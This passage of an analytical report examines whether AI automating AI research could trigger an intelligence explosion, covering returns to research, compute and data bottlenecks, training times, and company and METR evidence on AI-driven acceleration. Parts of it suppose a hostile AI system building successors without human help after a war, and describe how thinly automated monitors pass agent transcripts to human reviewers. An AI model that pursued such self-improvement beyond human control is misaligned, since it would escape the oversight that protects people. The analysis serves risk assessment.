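Ho and Whitfill estimate that the correction could cut r to a third of its value. This supposes that compute accounts for two-thirds of the effective research effort and labour for one-third, and that the two combine in the simplest way economists use, so that extra labour always helps but helps less when compute doesn't grow with it. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, too low to support an explosion. The top of the language-model interval would fall from 3.2 to about 1.07. Whether AI researchers could find ways to manage with less compute is a separate dispute.

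The correction could matter even more after a war. The people rebuilding AI might have fewer chips, because the fighting had destroyed some or the winners had seized them. An r measured while the industry's computing power was growing faster than ever would be a poor guide to how quickly they could progress.

A related problem is that some ideas save a lot of computing power only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Imagine an idea that cuts the compute needed for a small training run by 10% and for a huge one by 90%. A company doing small runs would measure a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency, while a company doing huge runs would measure a tenfold gain from the same research. As compute budgets grow, the measured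 gains from old ideas grow too, which raises the estimate of r even if nobody has a new idea.

Finding such ideas may also take a lot of computing power. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team reached roughly this conclusion in 2025, finding that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and check. If that is typical of AI research, r at a fixed supply of chips is lower than the paper-count figures suggest.

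### Reasons the true value could be higher

Some errors go the other way. Progress in language models depends on research that a count of language papers leaves out. For example, transformers commonly use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, an idea drawn largely from computer vision. The OpenAI figures have a similar gap, because the company uses ideas from universities without paying for the research.

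The missing research changes the estimate of r only if it grew at a different rate from the research that Ho and Whitfill counted. They think academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than those of the AI companies. If software efficiency doubled six times while the measured effort doubled four times, r would appear to be 1.5. If total effort, including the universities, doubled only three times, r would really be 2. The difference would be smaller if ideas from outside the companies tend to be less useful, as they may be when untested at the largest scale.

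A count of papers can also be too broad. Counting all of computer vision as language-model research, for example, would include a lot of work that never helped a language model. Chan and colleagues therefore don't say whether errors in measuring labour make estimates of r too high or too low, although Ho and Whitfill lean towards a higher r.

Most estimates of output also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, including better ways of letting it use tools. If software progress was faster than the training figures show, the same effort achieved more and r is higher. Progress may also have accelerated with newer *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, but an average growth rate can't show such a change.

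The effect of AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous is harder to estimate. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. If one brilliant AI researcher contributes more than any number of mediocre ones, improvements in capability would enlarge the effective workforce by more than the equations allow, and r would be higher. But if S measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown much more slowly in the past for the same research effort, which would imply a lower r.

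Only the correction for compute has a numerical estimate, and it is large enough to move every central estimate of r below 1. The reasons for a higher r are plausible, but nobody has shown that together they would offset a factor of three. Chan and colleagues write that the estimates "suggest radical acceleration after full automation" if no other bottlenecks emerge. Much depends on that condition, so it is easier to defend Ho and Whitfill's own reading that an explosion is plausible at face value and hard to rule out.

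### Past values in a different kind of workforce

Even a perfect measurement of past returns would describe a human workforce that grew over years, but researchers want to apply r to a workforce of AI systems that might grow far faster. AI systems wouldn't replace people all at once. Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose work Ord cites, model a mixed workforce in which the AI share rises as the systems become more efficient. During the transition, r alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates, because people still do part of the work.

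The equation behind the estimates also puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how advanced the software already is. If a company suddenly added a million AI researchers, it would get some benefit immediately, but most of them would become useful only after the software had advanced. Trammell's version seems closer to how research works, since many discoveries depend on earlier ones. It would make the early acceleration slower than a constant r implies, but it is even harder to estimate from the available data.

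### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the existing records would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Random assignment matters because the best researchers probably tend to work where the most compute is, so a simple comparison of companies would mix up the effects of talent and compute.

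The result could determine whether the estimates fall above or below 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and λ is about 1, halving a team's compute budget should reduce its progress by about 37%. Labour's share is then one-third, and the average r of 1.39 falls to 0.46 with a fixed supply of chips. If the team loses only 13% of its progress, compute accounts for about a fifth, and r becomes 1.11. That would remove the largest objection to the 1.39 but leave its other problems. The experiment would also need to test budgets well below the usual ones, because a team that copes with half its chips might make no progress with a hundredth.

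Another experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could try many ideas in small runs and use large runs only to confirm the best. Otherwise, computing power is a tighter limit and r at fixed compute is lower. Testing an idea at the largest scale requires as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations outside the AI companies could afford.

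Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Researchers could find out by training old and new model designs on the same data, then training the same design on old and new data. If data explained most of the improvement, Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely. They don't consider this decisive, because AI systems can also improve data by filtering out errors or writing new practice problems.

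A reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would reveal much that machine learning research doesn't already cover, and suggested looking at the actual tasks AI systems would have to take over and what stops them now. That would help to show when full automation might arrive, but not whether progress speeds up afterwards, which is what r measures.

AI companies could settle some of the uncertainty without experiments by publishing figures they presumably have. Cunningham and colleagues ask each company to publish how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing and how it divides research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute depends on a guess of between 59% and 75%, which the spending figures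 would replace.

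## Computing power, training time and tasks that resist automation

Estimates of r compare the growth of a workforce with the growing difficulty of its work. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments, people for any task AI can't do, time to train each new model, and data to train it on. If one of these runs short, progress could slow even if r is above 1 and there are millions of AI researchers.

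### Chips for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training one small model with the method and another without it. Both runs use chips, so if a company's AI workforce grows a thousandfold and its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

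How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A town that is short of snowploughs can hire more people with shovels, so σ is high. A taxi company with ten cars gains nothing by putting a hundred drivers on the same shift, so its σ is zero. A σ of 1 is the threshold below which the scarce input eventually limits total output, however much there is of the other.

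Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity, research effort F:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and F all start at 1. Labour then grows and compute doesn't:

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|
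| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Research effort, F, replaces labour in the equation for software progress, so the growth rate of S is δ·F^λ·S^(−β). Once F is close to its limit, only S^(−β) still changes, and it falls as S rises if ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu conclude that with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion in software alone needs φ, which they define as 1 − β, to be above 1, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without AI.

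If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, so labour counts only in proportion to its weight, 1 − γ. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which cut r to a third of its value, is based on this second case.

These conditions describe the long run, but the winners of a war would care more about the next few years. At σ = 0.9 the strict condition fails, yet research effort could still rise up to 512-fold with equal weights, or 38-fold if compute starts with two-thirds of the weight, before a lack of chips limited it. Either increase could be enough to produce several stronger generations of AI. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited AI labour would only double research effort.

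### Two values of σ from the same companies

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in that time. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. They estimated σ = 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. If that is right, a shortage of chips won't prevent an intelligence explosion.

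They then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run. The largest models have grown enormously, and experiments may have to grow with them to reveal anything useful about models of that size. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which research is like the taxi company.

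The two estimates conflict because the price of computing power fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. The companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. Judged by the falling price of compute, they were probably replacing people with something that had become cheaper, but judged by the rising price of experiments, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

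The data don't settle which account is right. The figures for raw computing power are somewhat better. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate a lot, which shouldn't have happened if the account based on raw computing power were correct.

The version based on experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, so the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate, which would make research compute nine times the compute used for final training runs instead of a third, although the two sources may define research differently.

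The analysis has 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but a different way of pricing compute lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold that decides whether an explosion is possible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a lot, σ is low.

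The main proposed way round the shortage is to learn more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over to the largest models, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. This helps an explosion only if AI researchers keep getting better at it, because a fixed advantage raises the pace only once. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small training runs. They also mention cheaper experiments, methods that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments at all.

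### Work that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work and AI can do 95 of them a hundred times as fast. Those 95 hours shrink to 0.95, but the other five don't change, so the project takes 5.95 hours and runs about 17 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only 20 times as fast. Automating more of the work would help more than speeding up the automated part. If AI did 99 of the 100 hours at the same speed, the project would run about 50 times as fast.

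The limit of 20 assumes that every project needs its full five hours of human work. Researchers may be able to use less of a scarce skill by doing more of something else, for example by testing a hundred mediocre ideas instead of waiting for an expert to pick the best one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. In his model σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and the highest possible research output, compared with people working alone, is

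1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. With α at 95% and σ at zero, the result is 20 again. With σ at 0.61, the value he uses, it is about 2,200. The gap between 20 and 2,200 depends entirely on a number that nobody has measured in AI research. The 0.61 comes from a general model of AI automation by Epoch AI, and Tadepalli allows anything from 0 to 0.83.

Research can approach that ceiling only if there is enough AI labour. Tadepalli calls this supply *effective compute*, the number of human researchers that the available chips could replace on tasks AI can do. Better software raises it even when the number of chips is fixed. In the long run, the growth of research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the decline in the share of tasks only humans can do.

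If only effective compute grows, a company gets more AI researchers for the same tasks, and people still have to do the rest. A fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks if only the automated share grows. For example, a company whose chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers still has 1,000 after they learn a new skill. Separating these two effects improves on models that treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one.

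An explosion therefore needs two returns to be above 1, one for efficiency and one for capability. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli's central figures put them at 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability returns are calculated the same way, but with the human-only share of tasks in place of efficiency and an adjustment for σ. His central figure for them is 3.45.

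No company publishes a list of all its research tasks and which of them AI can do, so he estimated the share that only humans can do from METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A human-only share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and 3.2% after two.

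Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software. If the stock of chips were fixed and software progress continued at the same pace, a doubling would take about 285 days, and the fall from 20% to 3.2% would take about 19 months.

The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the range of inputs to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. His four estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, which would put the efficiency returns between 0.1 and 1.36. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, and would mean that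 progress faded quickly.

His estimate for capability is less certain than it looks, since its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Task length may also be a poor guide to which tasks resist automation. A model that can work for a week on a programming task may still be bad at choosing a research direction, which can take an afternoon. The calculation also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% doesn't account for the problem Whitfill and Wu studied. In the other direction, the model always leaves some work that only humans can do, and it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient. Tadepalli's model would be the wrong one to use if AI soon did all the research.

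AI could also relieve a shortage of chips by helping to design and produce them. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled software and hardware research together and found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

This works because the strengths of feedback loops add up. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, better AI leads to better algorithms and brings in money for more chips and data, all of which improve AI further. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through money and chips add 0.4, the total is 1.1. That is above the threshold of 1, although neither part would be enough alone. But factories take years to build, so progress that depended on the hardware loop would take much longer to speed up. People who had just won a war against AI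 would probably also notice a new chip factory more easily than a new algorithm.

### Waiting for a model to train

A large training run can take three months or more, so a million AI researchers might finish a year's worth of improvements in a week and still have to wait three months for the next generation. Ord showed that a minimum length for these runs would prevent progress from becoming literally infinite but would not prevent it from accelerating.

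A company can reduce the wait by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, the company could train the same model in 45 days instead of 90, or train a more capable one for the full 90 days. It could also split the gain, training for 64 days with the equivalent of 1.4 times the original compute. The shorter the run, the smaller the gain in capability.

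Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would delay an explosion but would not prevent progress from speeding up. In its spreadsheet model, if the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long, and more than ten months in total unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. The delay depends on how much companies have already shortened their training runs when AI takes over the research. Forethought presents this as a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

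Companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround but say nobody knows how much improvement it can bring. It would give AI researchers small improvements between the large ones, and anyone watching only for new large training runs would miss them.

People could also misjudge the interval if training runs overlap. A company could divide its chips among three 90-day runs and start one every 30 days. A new model, and potentially a new opponent, would then appear every month. But each run would have a third of the chips, and a model's discoveries would help only with runs that began after it was ready, so the full loop would still take at least 90 days.

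### Where new data comes from

Much of the training data for AI models is text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 this supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People will also struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI systems that are better than they are.

Mathematics and programming can often avoid this problem because a computer can check a model's attempts automatically. If a check takes one minute, a single machine can do 1,440 a day. A biology experiment that takes two weeks can run only 26 times a year at one laboratory bench, and the results may be too noisy to show which attempt was better. More chips speed up the programming checks, but not an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

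AI research is mostly on the fast side of this divide. AI agents can change some training code, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. But each of these experiments needs compute, so getting plentiful data for AI research may require many chips.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data would slow an explosion. AI learned today's methods from human writing about them, including millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code for the transformer alone. When AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for it, and the next generation of AI may be worse at using the new method than AI was at using the old one. AI can write the tutorials itself, but producing enough varied examples takes compute, and models often learn less well from AI-written material than from human writing.

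Data quality could also get harder to improve. Companies now improve it by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. These methods only bring the data closer to the best human work. To go further, AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. It could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

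Forethought concludes that progress would still accelerate, because every step would be slowed by about the same factor. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the first four doublings of S take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 9, 7.1, 5.7 and 4.5 months. Together they would take about 26 months instead of 17½, but each would still be faster than the one before.

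This reasoning depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it grew by more than about 26% with each doubling, the doublings would take longer and longer. A constant handicap seems plausible for missing tutorials, since every new method starts without them. It seems less certain for data quality, because good examples may become harder to tell from bad ones as they get further beyond human ability.

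Forethought thinks that algorithms whose gains depend on ever larger training runs are a more serious problem and could stop an explosion altogether. If holding training compute constant would halve the pace of algorithmic progress, r would also halve, so an r of 1.39 would fall to about 0.7.

Slow feedback could also make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other useful work.

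Forethought thinks this gap would close quickly. A trained chess program can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games, and the transformer, first designed for text, now handles images and sound too. If AI found a way to learn from as few examples as people need, a few months of messy data might be enough for it to learn most jobs. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has found such a method, and Forethought also expects AI to learn less efficiently than people early in an explosion.

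### How soon the next generation could arrive

Suppose a generation of AI needs three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research 17 times as fast, it takes about five days, and the whole interval falls from six months to a little over three. Even instant research would leave the three months of training, so the winners of a war would gain a few months that no number of AI researchers could eliminate. But those researchers could keep working while the model trained and put everything they found into the next one, so each generation could be a much larger improvement even if generations might not arrive much faster.

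A shortage of chips has almost the opposite effect. Suppose S doubles in six months just before AI takes over the research, with λ = 1, β = 2/3 and σ = 0.5. Abundant AI labour doubles research effort, but further labour adds almost nothing. The next doublings take about 3, 4.8, 7.6 and 12 months. The most dangerous time would be just after automation, because winners who needed five months to prepare for each doubling would be two months late for the first. They would be about a week late for the second and have two and a half months to spare before the third.

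Tasks that only people can do would slow a hostile AI system most if it had no human help. A company's staff can do the last 5% of the work on a successor, but an AI system working alone would have to do that part badly or leave the successor unfinished. This protection could disappear quickly, since by Tadepalli's figures two more doublings of the time horizon would reduce the 5% to 0.8%.

The need to collect data would delay some abilities more than others. Successor AIs might improve at hacking every few months but take years to get much better at anything they could learn only from physical experiments. Defenders would then need to update their computer security far more often than their defences against new weapons.

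Any of these intervals could already be under way when people win. If a company was two months into a three-month training run when the fighting ended, and nobody stopped the run, the next generation would be one month away.

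## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI's effect on AI research can mean the share of the work AI does, how much it speeds up the researchers who use it, or how much it speeds up AI progress itself. A company could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code and makes its researchers twice as fast, but that its models improve only 1.2 times as fast, because scarce chips and tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. The Compounding premise depends on the pace of progress, but most published figures measure shares of work, and nearly all of those come from the AI companies themselves.

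### The share of the work

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured its own use of its Claude AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

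This share can rise without AI replacing much human work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, it wrote 6.4 times as many per engineer as an engineer merged in 2024. Even if engineers had stopped writing code altogether, only about one in six of Claude's lines would have replaced one a person used to write.

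The additional code can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of research.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody is involved. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI R&D was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3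 or above and none was at level 5.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work relies largely on Claude's own ratings. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. If the rating model always overstates AI's role by the same amount, the 26% figure is too high but the rise is still real.

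The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because the scale has discrete levels. Suppose level 4 begins at 85%, and Claude could do 80% of a typical task by itself in February and 90% in August. Many tasks would then move up a level within a few months, although Claude had improved only moderately at each. At least 64% of the work is now at level 3, so the headline figure could jump again in the same way.

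Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and scores how far current AI automates each one. Epoch drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, and calls it a best first attempt. Epoch's own researchers did the scoring, so it doesn't depend on a company's judgement of its own product, but they didn't have the companies' records.

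Human supervision at level 4 may be fairly thin. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Automatic monitors check every action. One monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The staff who set the tasks also see results, but they can't read everything the agents do.

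OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim is also based on the company's own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

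### The speed-up of researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because other developers have overestimated how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a 2025 study that found AI made engineers less productive, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

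Tests on fixed tasks are more reliable but cover narrower work. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns that these figures aren't real-world training speed-ups.

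In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a team closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

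The evidence is weaker for choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite this improvement as evidence for acceleration, but the sample consists of moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have had the better idea about 42% of the time, so a researcher who always followed its advice would be worse off.

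Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if agents succeeded half the time, both attempts would fail a quarter of the time.

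The newest systems can also fail at more routine work. GovAI notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. Where AI works faster, people don't always keep up. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude review proposed changes too, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

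These results also bear on the Design premise. A hostile AI system without human help could probably do much of the programming for a successor. But it would be much less likely to choose the right experiments, and nobody would correct its mistakes.

### The pace of AI progress

Until the autumn of 2026, there was little public evidence that AI had sped up AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in 2024, but AI agents didn't yet write much of any company's code, so they can't explain the acceleration. Epoch has since found fairly steady growth of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI has charted results on its real research tasks, and Ramez Naam reads the trend as flat.

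Anthropic was similarly cautious that September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with the model. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, though it did think progress had sped up. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

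In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic later gave METR access to scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with staff, and METR spent about 11 weeks analysing the data.

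In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that, by METR's comparison, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

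The two assessments may be closer than they appear. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the extra progress, AI alone has made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is more than the system card's 1.5 but less than a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report on the question. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it's hard to say exactly how much.

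METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that progress has accelerated, because METR is independent of Anthropic but used its internal data. The estimate still has serious weaknesses. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic also removed much of the detail, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

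The acceleration is also hard to see in released products. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The pattern becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. This makes the Response gap worse, because a government that judged the danger by the products on sale would be preparing for an older generation of models than it might have to face.

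### A calculation of whether the loop sustains itself

A faster pace can come from a loop that is too weak to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for the acceleration to continue without more staff or chips. Their condition is:

(g_A / g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The first term, r, is growth in algorithmic efficiency (g_A) divided by growth in research effort (g_R). The second term, ε_RC, is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and ε_CA is how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms.

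The calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives r = 1. It uses Epoch's index to measure capabilities, and the index data suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by more than 1%, a threshold of about 15% for each full point.

Nobody has measured how much each point adds to productivity, so the researchers made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Claude has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently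 strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain, which was for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Research effort also includes computing power, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple it. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the fourfold gain raises the total about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. The loop would then have to be five times stronger, which is the low end of Naam's estimate of five to ten times.

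But a 16-point average can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four brought that to four times. Each of the first 12 points would have raised productivity by about 3%, and each of the last four by about 28%. The loop could then already have passed the threshold, even though the average was below it.

The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates disagree. These are the gains needed if research effort triples each year:

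| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (includes later stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a newer estimate of the same) | 2.10 | 7% |

At tenfold growth the threshold falls to 7%, so an effect of 9% would exceed it and reverse the verdict. However, tenfold growth fits badly with the rest of the calculation. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with tenfold gains in efficiency, this should raise the index by about 24 or 25 points a year, but Epoch finds only 14. Threefold gains would give 16 to 18, which is much closer.

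Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, because running more AI researchers counts as more effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort had grown fivefold in a year for the same threefold gain in efficiency, r would be 0.68 and the threshold would rise to about 23%.

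Cunningham and colleagues leave out the slower feedback loop through money, chips and data. That loop would make self-sustaining acceleration easier. But they also warn that AI agents working alone may quickly use up the improvements they are good at finding.

The same numbers are a reason for caution about METR's estimate. With threefold gains in efficiency, software accounts for about 7 of the 16 to 18 points a year, and larger training runs account for the rest. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at the usual rate, software progress would have to become more than three times as fast for the index to rise twice as fast. That would be an enormous change in one year. It may have happened, but benchmark scores may also exaggerate the improvement.

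### Evidence that a loop has begun

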